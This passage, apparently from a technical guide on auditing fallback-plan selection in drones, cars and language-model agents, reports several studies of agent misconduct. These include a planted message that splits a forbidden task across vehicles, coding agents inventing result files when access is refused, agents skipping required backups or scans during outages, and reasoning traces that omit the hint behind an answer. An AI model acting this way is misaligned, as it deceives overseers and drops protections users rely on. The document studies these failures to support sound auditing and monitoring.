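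In practice, a detection delay is the sum of several shorter delays. In *Model-Based On-Board Decision Making for Autonomous Aircraft*, Schumann, Mahadevan and colleagues describe software that NASA tested on an eight-rotor drone. One of its rules ignores a wrong heading that lasts less than two seconds, its monitors run once a second, and the planner receives a new health report every two seconds. A heading fault could therefore take about five seconds to reach the planner, which still has to search for a plan. This delay hardly affects a battery deadline, but a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 50 metres in that time.

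### Three kinds of plan monitor

A gate cannot detect problems that arise after it has approved a plan. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin and colleagues compared their system, which keeps checking during execution, with five other approaches in 1,000 randomized simulated trials. Methods that filtered actions beforehand did so as well as their system, but only theirs detected violations during execution, catching 61.3% of them. When conditions drifted during a task, it reduced unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2%. The researchers designed the simulation themselves, and even continuous monitoring missed many violations.

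What a plan monitor should look for depends on what the designers mean by a plan that is still good. The earliest approach was to check whether the remaining steps could still succeed. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described PLANEX, a program that carried out plans for Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Its inputs are the goal, the steps of the plan, and what each step requires and changes. From these, PLANEX works out what must be true before each step for that step and all the later ones to achieve the goal. If $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the steps and $G$ is the goal, the conditions are, in modern notation,

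$$K_{n+1} = G \qquad\qquad K_i = \text{Pre}(a_i) \wedge \text{Regress}(K_{i+1}, a_i)$$

where $\text{Pre}(a_i)$ is what step $i$ requires, and the second part is what must already be true for $K_{i+1}$ to hold after the step.

During execution, PLANEX finds the latest of these conditions that holds and continues from there. If none holds, it triggers replanning. Suppose the survey drone's plan is to climb to a safe height, fly to base and land. If it is already high enough, it skips the climb. If a gust pushes it down on the way, the condition for flying to base fails but the condition for climbing holds, so it climbs again. If a vehicle parks on the landing spot, no condition holds, and the selector has to run again.

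PLANEX keeps following a plan that can still succeed, even when the reason for choosing it no longer holds. Suppose the drone has a broken receiver and is returning to base only because a truck is on the landing pad, and the truck drives away. PLANEX continues because the return still works, although the drone's policy for a broken receiver prefers the pad. *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) addresses this gap with a monitor for a planner called Prodigy. The monitor takes the planner's decisions and the facts behind each one, including facts about alternatives the planner found but did not pursue, and checks whether any of these facts has changed. If one has, the planner considers whether to revise the plan. The paper mainly concerns changes that occur while a planner is still working, but a system can watch the same facts after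 it starts to act.

A changed fact does not necessarily make another plan better. Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, therefore checked whether the current plan is still the best one. Their inputs are the plan, its cost and the alternatives left over from the original search, each with an optimistic estimate of its cost. When the world differs from the prediction, the monitor updates only the affected conditions and costs. If the current plan $\pi$ can still succeed, the test is

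$$c(\pi) \le \min_j b_j$$

where $c(\pi)$ is the plan's remaining cost and $b_j$ is the lowest that alternative $j$ could cost. If the inequality holds, no listed alternative can be cheaper and the system continues. Otherwise it plans again. In tests with simulated execution failures, this check was much faster than replanning after every discrepancy. The monitor needs to keep options that were unusable at first, because otherwise it can't notice when one becomes usable.

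The difference is clearest if the operator's policy is to choose the plan with the fewest penalty points. Suppose each minute in the air adds 1 point and landing at the pad adds another 5, because someone has to collect the drone. Returning totals 6 points and diverting 8, so the drone returns. The table shows what each monitor would do if something changed just after the drone set off, while it had energy to spare.

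| Change | Can the remaining steps succeed? | Have the reasons changed? | Is the plan still the best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gust pushes the drone below its safe height | Repeat the climb | No alert | Continue |
| A headwind raises the cost of returning to 7 | Continue | Alert the planner | Continue |
| A headwind raises the cost of returning to 9 | Continue | Alert the planner | Plan again |
| A vehicle blocks the landing spot at the base | Plan again | Alert the planner | Plan again |

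The right monitor depends on the form of the policy. If the policy is a set of permitted plans, the monitor only has to check that the chosen plan is still in the set and can still succeed. If the policy is a strict ranking, the monitor also has to watch for a higher-ranked plan becoming usable. Comparing costs makes sense only if the policy assigns costs to plans. An auditor should check that the monitor fits the policy, because switching to a lower-cost plan could violate a policy that doesn't include costs.

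### False alarms and repeated switching

A monitor that checks often has many chances to be wrong. If it checks once a second and gives a false alarm in one check out of 1,000, the operator should expect about 1.2 false alarms in a 20-minute flight, which has 1,200 checks. If the monitor acts only after three alarms in a row, and the errors are independent, false activations fall to about one in a million flights, but detection takes two seconds longer. In practice, errors often cluster. If low sun blinds the camera for ten seconds, three consecutive alarms are little more reliable than one.

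The number of interventions also depends on what the monitor checks. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), researchers injected mission faults into 108 test runs per method. A monitor that checked only the current state of the mission triggered about 30 fallbacks per run on average. One that predicted the vehicle's future but didn't check the mission triggered about three. These counts don't show which fallbacks were necessary, so an auditor has to compare each alarm with the true state of the test.

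Alarms that come and go can also make a system switch back and forth. Suppose the reading from the landing pad alternates between free and occupied every minute. The drone flies towards the pad when the pad seems free and towards the base when it doesn't. The base and the pad are in opposite directions, so after two minutes the drone is back where it started. If the switching starts at minute 6, three of these cycles use up the time until minute 12, the drone's last chance to return. Every choice follows the policy, so an auditor who checked the choices one at a time would find nothing wrong.

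Designers usually prevent oscillation between plans with two thresholds and a waiting period. For example, the drone could stop navigating by camera when its position error exceeds 5 metres, and resume only after the error has stayed below 3 metres for 30 seconds. If the policy scores plans, the drone could switch only when the new plan's score is better by a set margin. PX4's return for low flight time never reverses, which prevents oscillation but also keeps the drone from using a better option that appears later.

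### A gate that repeats the selector's mistake

A gate offers less protection than it seems to if it relies on the same evidence as the selector. Suppose the selector makes a wrong choice 1% of the time and the gate misses 5% of wrong choices. If these errors are independent, a wrong choice gets through 0.05% of the time. Now suppose that 40% of the selector's wrong choices happen because dirt on the camera lens makes an occupied pad look free. If the gate uses the same camera, it will miss all of these. The rate becomes

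$$0.01 \times (0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.05) = 0.0043$$

or 0.43%, which is more than eight times as high. Tests that gave the gate randomly chosen bad plans would not reveal this, because they would leave the camera working.

Writing the gate separately doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent. *Design Diversity* (2001), a review of research on building two versions of a program, reports that very little was known about how to choose design differences that make the versions fail in different situations. Using different sensors is a more promising start, although fog can affect two different cameras at once. Sharing a model of the hardware causes the same problem. For example, the simulator that used Livingstone's own model could not reveal a fault mode missing from that model.

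F3269 allows monitors to use different methods and inputs, but its design passes the data for both the monitors and the recovery functions through one input manager. The input manager checks that values are in range and consistent with each other, and an error that passes these checks can reach both. An auditor can trace each of the gate's inputs back to its sensor and mark every part that the selector also uses. The tester should then disturb those parts at the source. For the survey drone, the tester would put dirt on the lens, park a vehicle on the pad and see whether the gate stops the diversion. If it doesn't, a pressure sensor on the pad could supply independent evidence.

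### When the evidence is missing

When a monitor has received no report of a problem, a report may have been lost. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, built a monitor that reports "unknown" in this case. They tested it on a simulated reconnaissance mission with three aircraft and one ground vehicle. The mission's orders prohibited compiling a full profile of a certain facility without approval. A planted message led the language models planning the mission to divide the work among the vehicles. Each action was allowed on its own, so the monitors on the individual vehicles found nothing wrong. A central monitor that combined their reports found three violations: the forbidden profile, too much total radio transmission, and an unauthorized entry into a restricted zone.

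The new monitor's verdict has two parts. The first is "violation", "no violation" or "unknown", and the second describes how complete the evidence is. Each report carries an identifier, so a gap in the identifiers shows that a report was lost. A clock at the mission's base ticks once a second, so the monitor can detect when a vehicle stops reporting. If the evidence is incomplete, the monitor changes "no violation" to "unknown".

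| Condition | Ordinary central monitor | Monitor that can answer "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| All reports arrive | 3 violations found | 3 violations found |
| One report is lost | 2 found, 1 wrongly cleared | 2 found, 1 unknown |
| One vehicle is jammed | 1 found, 2 wrongly cleared | 1 found, 2 unknown |

Both monitors found six of the nine violations, and the new one was better only in how it reported the other three. The researchers also ran 500 randomized missions, dropping one relevant report in each. The ordinary monitor cleared a real violation in every mission, while the new one never did. The researchers correctly attribute this to the design, since the new monitor could detect every loss they introduced. Wrong clearances returned when they removed either the gap check or the clock. The new monitor can't detect that a report is missing if it was lost before the system stored and numbered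 it.

When a rule depends on something not having happened, an auditor needs complete evidence to confirm a violation, because lost evidence can make a permitted action look like one. Kekatos and colleagues argue that lost evidence can hide a violation but never create one. However, their formula for unauthorized entry counts an entry as a violation if no authorization came before it, so a permitted entry looks forbidden if the authorization message is lost. They found no false violations when they repeated a harmless mission under the same faults, but the formula can still produce them. An auditor should therefore check for missing evidence whether the verdict is "violation" or "no violation".

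Evidence can also go out of date after it arrives. *EmbodiedIntentBench* (2026), a benchmark for mobile robots, sets a deadline for each request and counts an answer as timely evidence only if it meets that deadline. A late answer doesn't necessarily make the whole mission fail. The survey drone could apply the same idea to its picture of the landing pad. If the policy sets a limit of 20 seconds and the picture is 90 seconds old, the pad's status should change from "free" to "unknown".

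The policy must then specify what the drone does when the answer is "unknown". It could treat "unknown" as "not usable", which is cautious for a single plan. But if a failed camera makes several plans unknown at once, this rule could force an unnecessary landing. The drone could also look for better evidence. The NASA software that Schumann and colleagues describe marks a test as "unknown" when it has no data, and its planner can run extra diagnostic procedures to tell possible faults apart. Similarly, the survey drone could turn its camera towards the pad and take a new picture, if it does so before its options expire. At minute 14, it has one minute left to confirm that the pad is free and start the diversion. If it can't, it still has until minute 17 to land where it is.

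## When a language model makes the choice

Suppose the survey drone's operator replaces the program that reads the policy table with a language model. The model receives the table and a description of the situation as text, and returns the name of a plan. The auditor can still use the fault grid, a gate and a plan monitor, because none of them depends on how the selector works. But the selection rule is now spread across billions of numerical weights, so the auditor has to get nearly all the evidence from the model's choices.

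A language model can choose different plans in the same situation. Many systems let the model pick each word partly at random, so even identical input can lead to different plans. If the model chooses wrongly one time in 20, 20 repeats of the same test will miss the error about 36% of the time. Changing the wording or order of the messages can also change the choice, and repeating a test with the same text will never reveal this. The model may also answer with a plan outside the pre-specified set, such as flying lower and finishing the survey without a position estimate.

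Software agents built on language models usually have a looser structure than the drone. The model requests a *tool*, a program such as a flight search or a payment service. The software around the model runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. If the tool fails, the model's only information about the failure is the text of that result. It may then retry, correct the request, use another tool or stop. Often there is no written list of fallback plans, so to audit the choice, someone has to work out in advance what the agent should do after each failure.

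### Failures that look like answers

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this for 400 tasks in a benchmark called ToolMaze. Each task is a graph in which points are tool calls and arrows show which results feed into later calls. For example, an agent might look up a share price, convert it to euros and email the result. The researchers built each graph before they wrote the user's request, so that a program could list every valid route through it.

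The tasks come in four levels of 100 each. At the simplest level, the graph is a single chain with no alternatives. At the second, the agent can replace a step with an equivalent tool or a short sequence of tools. The third level has alternative routes of several tools each, and the fourth combines several such choices in a longer task. All 270 tools are simulations with predictable outputs.

ToolMaze then makes a tool fail in one of four ways, each with its own correct response.

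| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit:** the tool returns an error message | Try again | Take another route, or stop if there is none |
| **Implicit:** the tool returns a plausible but wrong result | Detect the error and try again | Detect the error, then take another route, or stop if there is none |

An implicit fault might be a booking without a confirmation number, Tokyo's weather in reply to a question about Beijing, or a list of two items with a stated total of ten. A language model wrote these results, with instructions to make each error detectable by common sense. The agent can't avoid a fault by happening to start with an alternative tool, because the fault then moves to that tool. Every model receives the same faulty response.

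Zhu and colleagues use three measures. The success rate counts tasks that the agent completes, or correctly stops when no route remains. The recovery rate covers only the runs in which the agent met the fault, and counts those in which it responded correctly, even if the task later failed. The recovery cost compares $c$, the number of tool calls the agent made from the fault onwards, with $c^*$, the fewest it needed:

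$$\text{cost} = 1 - \frac{c^*}{\max(c, c^*)} \cdot s$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that needed four calls and used six has a cost of 0.33, and an agent that failed has a cost of 1.

The average cost can be misleading because ToolMaze assigns zero cost to runs in which the agent never reached the fault. Under permanent implicit faults, the open model Qwen3.5-397B had a lower average cost than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (69% against 92%), but it recovered less often (4.8% against 7.1%). Qwen also failed far more tasks without faults, so it probably reached fewer of the faults. An auditor should calculate the cost only from runs in which the fault occurred.

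The researchers ran the tasks with two sets of instructions, one of which warned the agent that tools might fail. The table gives the success rates of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Fault | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 76.3% |
| Explicit, temporary | 49.0% | 75.5% |
| Explicit, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% |
| Implicit, temporary | 5.8% | 27.8% |
| Implicit, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% |

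With the warning, temporary error messages did almost no damage. Wrong results still caused nearly three tasks in four to fail, although the warning included an instruction to check whether the data made sense. The other eight models had the same weakness. With the warning, the average recovery rate across all nine was 37 percentage points lower for implicit faults than for explicit ones. An auditor who tests a selector only with error messages will therefore miss the harder cases, in which the selector must first recognize that a choice is necessary.

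The warning also contained part of the policy. The standard instructions required the agent to complete every part of the task and did not mention stopping, while the longer ones explained when to stop and report the problem. This matters most for a permanent explicit fault in a single chain, where stopping is the only correct choice. With the longer instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate in these tasks rose from 9% to 60%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose only from 6% to 21%. An auditor can reasonably attribute many of the failures under the standard instructions to the instructions themselves, but not Claude's 79% failure rate after it had been told when to stop.

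Zhu and colleagues report that they included the warning only in runs with faults. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a warned agent would also reject good results, which an auditor should test before recommending such a warning. Since the runs without faults had no warning, both no-fault figures for each model came from the same instructions. They differ by up to 3.5 points, which gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance.

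A model's general performance did not reliably predict how well it recovered from faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate without faults, but it did worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro (49% against 68%) when error messages were temporary and the warning was absent. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with about 18 points more success on fault-free tasks but only about 5 points more recovery, although comparing six models from several developers can't isolate the effect of size. An operator who replaces the model in a selector should repeat the fault tests, even if the new model is better at everything else.

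### The same error in a different place

The choice can also depend on where the error appears. Each message in an agent's conversation is labelled with its source, such as the user, the model or a tool. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with three kinds of error. The correct action was to repeat the call after a temporary error, correct the value if the error named a wrong one, and stop and tell the user if the tool refused access. Each model always produced its most likely next word, so the same input gave the same answer every time and any difference had to come from the arrangement of the conversation.

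When the error stayed in the tool's message, as it usually does, five of the six original models in the first study repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. When the software removed the failed call and restated the error in the user's message, the same five almost always responded correctly to temporary and correctable errors. However, some models then stopped less often when stopping was the correct response, most clearly Llama-3.3-70B, which was tested in the second study.

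| What the model received after a refusal of access | Correct stops |
|---|---|
| The error in the tool's message, with no added advice | 95% |
| A note with advice in the user's earlier message, and the failed call removed | 2% |
| The same note in a new user message, and the failed call kept | 100% |

The note had the same wording in the last two rows. It said that retrying could not help and that the model should tell the user what had happened. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, still stopped in 0 of 60 cases when given a blunter note that ordered it not to call any tool again. Adding a new user message after the failed call raised this to 59.

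The arrangement that worked best for the Llama models was not best for every model. Without Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, the average difference between the two ways of placing the note was close to zero, and Qwen2.5-7B did 2.8 points worse when the note was in a new message. The researchers also tested 30 points in six real coding sessions. In these tests, both arrangements put the note in a new user message and differed only in whether the failed call stayed in the conversation. Qwen3.6-27B took the correct action 57.8% of the time when the call stayed and 45.6% when it was removed. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

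An auditor should therefore treat the software that assembles the conversation as part of the selector. If the drone's operator moves the sensor report from a tool message to a user message, the old test results may no longer apply, even though the model and the policy are the same. The fault grid also needs to be larger. Six situations, each with five wordings, three placements and 20 repeats, take 1,800 model calls, which is feasible. The auditor should report the error rate for each wording and placement separately, because a case like the 2% above could be lost in an average.

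Woo and colleagues also built software that recognizes error messages and automatically adds the matching note. On explicit errors in ToolMaze, it raised the pass rate by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 points for larger ones. It had no measurable effect on another benchmark with longer tasks. The software attached the correct advice to only 30% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong advice to 4%, and none to the rest. A version that was given the exact type of each fault did 17 to 19 points better, which suggests that diagnosing the errors limited the result more than placing the notes did. Advice to retry can also be dangerous, because if a payment service times out after taking the money, retrying may charge the customer twice. Woo and colleagues recommend limiting this advice to calls that are safe to repeat, but their software does not check for this.

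Good advice can cause errors if the model sees it at the wrong time. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write themselves lessons about past failures and keep them in view during later tasks. When the researchers deleted these lessons, the average score in a simulated online shop rose from 0.335 to 0.391. In one run, an agent following such lessons found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it.

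Their own system stores the lessons outside the conversation and shows the agent at most five, only when it detects a matching failure. They copied the agent's state at 200 such moments and ran one copy with help and one without. The agent recovered in 60.5% of cases with help and 33.5% without. Its final score was better with help in 74 pairs, the same in 101 and worse in 25. The recovery figures come from the system's own checker, but human reviewers agreed with 82% of its judgments in a separate sample. A short policy written by designers may distract a model less than a long list of its own lessons. Even so, an auditor should test the drone's model on ordinary flights with the whole policy in view, to see whether it diverts when nothing is wrong.

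### Does the model choose better than chance?

To keep a model from inventing plans, a designer can have ordinary code accept only the numbers on a menu, as the research vessel's software did. *AutoAgent0* (2026) uses such a menu for a simulated car and compares the model's choices with random ones.

A separate driving program proposes paths for the car. A verifier with fixed rules checks, among other things, that each path avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress. If no path passes, Claude Opus 5, a language model that can also read images, uses the front camera view to pick a manoeuvre, such as braking, creeping forward, passing the obstacle or reversing. Ordinary code turns the manoeuvre into an exact path, which the verifier also checks. If three attempts produce no acceptable path, the car brakes.

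The researchers added these abilities one at a time. In every row of the table, the driving program and the verifier are the same.

| Response when no path passes | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per 100 routes |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 74.0% | 5.0 |
| Pick a manoeuvre at random | 73.0% | 21.0 |
| Model picks the manoeuvre | 77.0% | 12.5 |
| Model picks, and code searches for the best speed, distance and so on | 77.3% | 20.0 |
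| The same, with up to three attempts but no feedback | 77.3% | 12.5 |
| The same, with feedback from the verifier after each rejection | 83.4% | 14.5 |

The random row shows that extra fallback plans are of little use without a good selector. With random choice, the car completed about as many routes as with braking alone but had four times as many collisions. Random choice is also a useful baseline for any audit. If the survey drone's model chose no better than random among the usable plans, the operator would have no reason to keep the model.

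The largest improvement was a 6-point rise in the success rate when the model was told why the verifier had rejected a path. Giving it three attempts without this feedback did not raise the rate. However, the version with feedback also removed the rejected type of manoeuvre from the menu, so some of the improvement may have come from forcing the model to try something else. A test that removed the manoeuvre without giving a reason would separate the two effects.

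Per 100 routes, the full system with feedback completed about nine more than braking alone, but it also had between nine and ten more collisions. A stopped car rarely hits anything, but it may wait behind an obstacle until its time runs out. Passing the obstacle avoids that wait but creates new chances of a collision. Both versions were much safer than the driving program without a verifier, which had 44.5 collisions per 100 routes and completed 63.4% of the routes.

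The operator has to decide, as a matter of policy, whether the extra journeys are worth the extra collisions. If avoiding collisions always takes priority over progress, braking is the better response. If the policy weighs collisions against progress, the answer depends on how severe the collisions were, which a count does not show. An auditor should report both the success rate and the collision figure, because the success rate alone makes the full system look better in every respect.

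Some of the remaining failures were errors of perception. With perfect information about its surroundings, the system completed 90.3% of routes and had 11 collisions per 100. The choice of model also mattered. GPT-6 Astra completed the same share of routes as Claude Opus 5 with slightly fewer collisions, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B completed 80.5% and had 21 collisions per 100.

The models differed when a vehicle blocked the road. Qwen switched from creeping to swerving and back, but it kept misjudging the other vehicle's movement and the space available, and its run ended with a collision and a timeout. Astra also misjudged the vehicle's movement at first, but it braked and waited, which left it time to correct the mistake. It then correctly predicted that the vehicle would not move and passed it on the right.

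*AutoAgent0* also includes a comparison with AESOP, the method by Sinha and colleagues that kept a quadrotor's landing regions reachable while a language model was still deciding. The comparison used one run on each of 160 routes.

| System | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|
| Driving program alone | 63.8% |
| With AESOP, adapted for the car | 48.8% |
| With adapted AESOP and AutoAgent0's manoeuvres | 61.3% |
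| With AutoAgent0 | 83.8% |

These results are little evidence of how well AESOP serves its original purpose. The AutoAgent0 researchers adapted it, and their version could only continue driving or head for a place to stop. They suggest that it intervened too often for these scenarios, and a system that often stops will complete fewer routes. Adding AutoAgent0's manoeuvres raised AESOP's success rate by 12.5 points, so a large part of the gap came from the list of options. The other 22.5 points have no single explanation, because the two systems also differ in when they intervene, how they plan a path and whether they use feedback.

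The choices of AESOP and the other methods in the comparison could also be overridden, because their path replaced the driving program's path only if the verifier scored it higher. In one scene with animals crossing the road, a simple safety rule selected braking, but the driving program's path scored higher and the car later had collisions. An auditor who looked only at the rule's output would find the right choice, even though the car did not brake in time.

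### Obligations that outlast the plan

A menu of fallback plans is harder to enforce when an agent can combine tools freely. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks in which it had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and test it. When the service refused access, the agent should have reported the problem, but it wrote a result file in two of six runs with one model and three of six with a larger one. It had no data, so it must have made up the contents. With the software that adds notes about errors, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. The sample is small, but it shows how an agent can invent an option that no policy would include.

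An agent can also omit something the task requires while using only approved tools. For example, an agent might have to scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it. If the scanner is down, the agent can upload the report without scanning it. The scan is an obligation, like the drone's approved area. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, tested how often agents drop such obligations when a service is unavailable.

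The researchers gave seven models 12 kinds of task that involved changing files, uploading them or querying a database. Before acting, the agent had to back up the original file, scan the upload or check its access. The researchers simulated outages, either in the protective service or at random, and ran 756 trials, almost all of which ended normally. They judged protection by what had happened to the files and data rather than by the agent's account.

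| | No outage | Random outages | Outage of the protective service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended normally | 251 | 247 | 249 |
| Runs that lacked a required protection at any point | 33.5% | 37.2% | 49.4% |
| Runs that dropped a protection after an outage | None possible | 9 | 41 |

In 39 of the 50 runs in which the agent dropped a protection after an outage, it still completed the task, so a check of the finished work would have missed the violation. The difference between 9 and 41 is partly because a random outage was less likely to affect the protective service.

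The first column is at least as important. Agents skipped a required protection in a third of runs when everything was working. GPT-4.1 mini worked without protection from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with a failed protective service, so its record of never dropping a protection after an outage is misleading. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 such runs. An auditor should therefore measure how often the agent meets its obligations when nothing has failed before testing what an outage changes.

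Ma and colleagues ran a further 1,296 trials with four models to test whether clearer information would help. They varied whether the service reported that the operation had failed, was incomplete or had an unknown status. The agent dropped a protection in 43 of 143, 44 of 143 and 48 of 142 runs respectively, so the wording made little difference overall. Longer outages made DeepSeek V4 Pro much worse but had no consistent effect on Qwen Plus. In 68 runs, the agent went ahead even though a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing. An instruction or a warning can improve a model's choices, but an operator can't rely on either to enforce an obligation.

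The researchers' defence, ARGUS, puts the enforcement in ordinary software outside the model. Before each sensitive action, it works out which obligations apply and which of them lack valid evidence. If $O(P, a, s)$ is the set of obligations that the policy $P$ attaches to action $a$ in state $s$, and $E$ is the evidence so far, the unmet obligations are

$$U = \{o \in O(P, a, s) : E \text{ contains no valid evidence for } o\}$$

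and ARGUS allows the action only if $U$ is empty. A failed service can't remove an obligation from this set, because the obligations come from the policy and not from the agent's plan.

The evidence applies to one file and one action. For an upload, ARGUS records a digital fingerprint of the scanned file and its destination. If the agent edits the file after the scan, the fingerprint no longer matches and the file needs another scan. If the scanner fails after the agent has received permission to upload, the permission remains valid and only the scan is missing.

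The agent may meet an obligation differently from the original plan by submitting a new sequence of steps, which ARGUS tests in isolation, using copies of any files the task involves. For example, an agent whose backup service is down can copy the original file with another tool and then edit it. ARGUS rejects a sequence that edits the file first, because the copy would contain the edits. Each approval is good for one use, and ARGUS checks the obligations again just before each step in case something has changed.

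Ma and colleagues tested four models in 864 trials, half of which included outages. A third of the trials had no defence, a third used a version of ARGUS that only blocked forbidden actions, and a third used a version that also explained what was missing and how to proceed. There were 97 violations in the trials without ARGUS and none in the 576 trials with it. The researchers point out that a correctly built gate should achieve this. The result is good evidence that the gate worked in these tasks, but ARGUS can't check actions that bypass it or enforce obligations that nobody wrote down.

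Blocking alone often left the work unfinished. During outages, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 when it also received help. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Qwen Plus improved less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost no room to improve. The agent had the same legitimate recovery tools in every version, and in many of the unfinished tasks it failed to find a permitted way to continue. An auditor should therefore not treat every unfinished task as a correct stop. ARGUS approved only 23 complete plans during the experiment, and the agents carried out 21 of them, so most of the benefit probably came from the explanations.

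Permission can also expire between the choice and the action. In a separate test, the researchers ran the same 224 scripted cases on two versions of ARGUS. In 112 of them, the action relied on permission that was out of date, for instance because its owner had withdrawn it or changed its scope. The version that used the permission from the start of the session allowed all 112 actions, while the version that checked again at the moment of action rejected them all. A gate for the survey drone should likewise compare a return route with the currently approved area, because the operator may have closed part of the original area since take-off.

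### What the model's explanation proves

Unlike a priority list, a language model can produce an explanation of its choice in ordinary language. An auditor who can't read the selection rule may be tempted to read the explanation instead. Some models also produce a *reasoning trace*, which is text they write before the answer. A trace can leave out things that changed the decision, even though it looks like a record of how the model decided.

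Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, the trace mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old, and the questions were not about fallback plans, but the experiment shows that a convincing trace can omit the fact that determined the answer.

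The placement of an error could easily be such a fact. Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 2% or 100% of cases depending on how the software arranged the same note. An explanation that mentioned only the refused access could not account for this difference, since access was refused both times. This is an inference, because Woo and colleagues measured the model's actions, not its explanations. They also cite *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), in which researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it word for word as coming from another source. The models then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often in maths and logic tasks. If a drone's reasoning trace repeats a wrong battery reading without comment, the model might still have recognized the same error in a message from someone else.

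The traces may also be worth reading. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) distinguish reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer from reasoning that only justifies it. If a task is too hard to solve without writing out the steps, the trace is more likely to reveal what the model is doing. Calculating whether a drone can reach two landing sites in turn might be that hard, but picking one of four plans from a short table probably isn't, so an auditor should expect to learn less from the explanation of that choice.

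A model can also diagnose the situation correctly in its trace and still make the wrong choice. In one ToolMaze example from Zhu and colleagues, a model recognized that a tool's data were permanently corrupted but called the next tool when it should have stopped. One example doesn't establish how often this happens, but because it can happen, an auditor should record a correct diagnosis in the trace as evidence about the diagnosis only and check the action separately.

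An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the fact it mentions. Suppose the survey drone's receiver is broken and the pad is usable. The model diverts to the pad, and its stated reason is that the battery is too low to return to base. The auditor first checks whether the battery reading in the model's input was too low. If so, the auditor reruns the situation 50 times with the low battery and 50 times with a full one, changing nothing else.

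If the model diverts 48 times with the low battery and 47 times with the full one, the battery had little or no effect and the explanation was probably wrong. The choice was still correct, because the policy requires the drone to divert to a usable pad when the receiver is broken, whatever the battery level. If the model diverts only 3 times with the full battery, the explanation was accurate about what influenced the choice, but the model is following the wrong rule and will usually break the policy when the battery is full.

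## Recording the choice

Every check on a past choice depends on what the system stored at the time. For example, if a language model gives battery level as its reason for a choice, an auditor can test that reason only if the system stored the battery reading the model received. A *selection record* is the log entry that lets a reviewer reconstruct one choice. Each of its fields should help answer one of the five questions about the trigger, the diagnosis, the choice, its execution and its outcome.

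### The fields of a selection record

Suppose the survey drone flies into radio jamming, and its policy permits it to continue using its camera or return to base. The operator has no preference, so the selector picks at random, with a 70% chance of continuing and a 30% chance of returning, and on this flight it picks returning.

| Field | What an auditor can check | Entry for the drone |
|---|---|---|
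| Trigger | Was there a real event? | 10:32:04: position jumped 9 metres in one second (limit 5) |
| Sensor inputs | Were the readings good and recent? | Radio noise high, 0.4 seconds old; camera position error 2 metres (limit 5); pad free, picture 8 seconds old; road below; 14 minutes of energy |
| Diagnoses and their probabilities | Was the diagnosis right? | Receiver jammed 0.96, broken 0.04 |
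| Options considered | What could the drone have done? | Continue, return, divert and hover: usable. Land: not usable |
| Options rejected, and why | Was the choice allowed? | Continue: permitted, not drawn. Divert: not permitted under jamming. Hover: not permitted, cause clear. Land: road below |
| Policy and software versions | Which rules and programs applied? | Policy 7, selector 3.2, camera software 5.1, with a fingerprint of each file |
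| Random seed | Can a reviewer repeat the draw? | 48213 |
| Selection probability | How likely was this choice? | 0.30 |
| Gate result | Did the separate check pass the plan? | Passed: route inside the approved area, enough energy |
| Action taken | Did the drone do what it chose? | Turned for base at 10:32:07, no later change of plan |
| Outcome | Did it work, and by what measure? | Landed at base at 10:38:17, undamaged, with 7 minutes 50 seconds of energy; receiver healthy on inspection |

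The record should give specific reasons for rejecting a plan because each reason leads to a different correction. If the drone wrongly ruled out landing because it mistook a dry ditch for a road, engineers have to fix its ground detection. If diverting would have been better, the operator has to change the policy. The record should also list every plan each time, because the software may never have evaluated a missing plan, perhaps because the program that checks the pad had crashed.

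The 0.96 is the drone's estimate of the probability that its receiver is jammed. The 0.30 is the selection probability, which is how often the selector would return to base given exactly these inputs. A fixed priority list has a selection probability of 1. For a language model, the operator may have to estimate it by repeating the request. The seed is the number that starts a program's random draws, so the same program with the same seed and inputs draws the same option. A reviewer who later wants to repeat or reweigh the choice needs both the selection probability and the seed.

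The recorded versions have to cover data files as well as programs, since program versions alone would not have explained the planner's unexpected search on Deep Space 1. If a language model makes the choice, the record must also include the exact text it received, with the order and label of each message, because these can change the choice. The model's explanation should go in a separate field from the reasons for rejection, which should come from the code that tested the conditions.

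The software should record everything up to and including the gate result before the plan starts, then add the action and the outcome as later entries instead of editing the first one. Otherwise, someone who already knows that the drone landed safely could change the recorded diagnosis to fit.

### Why a list of actions is insufficient

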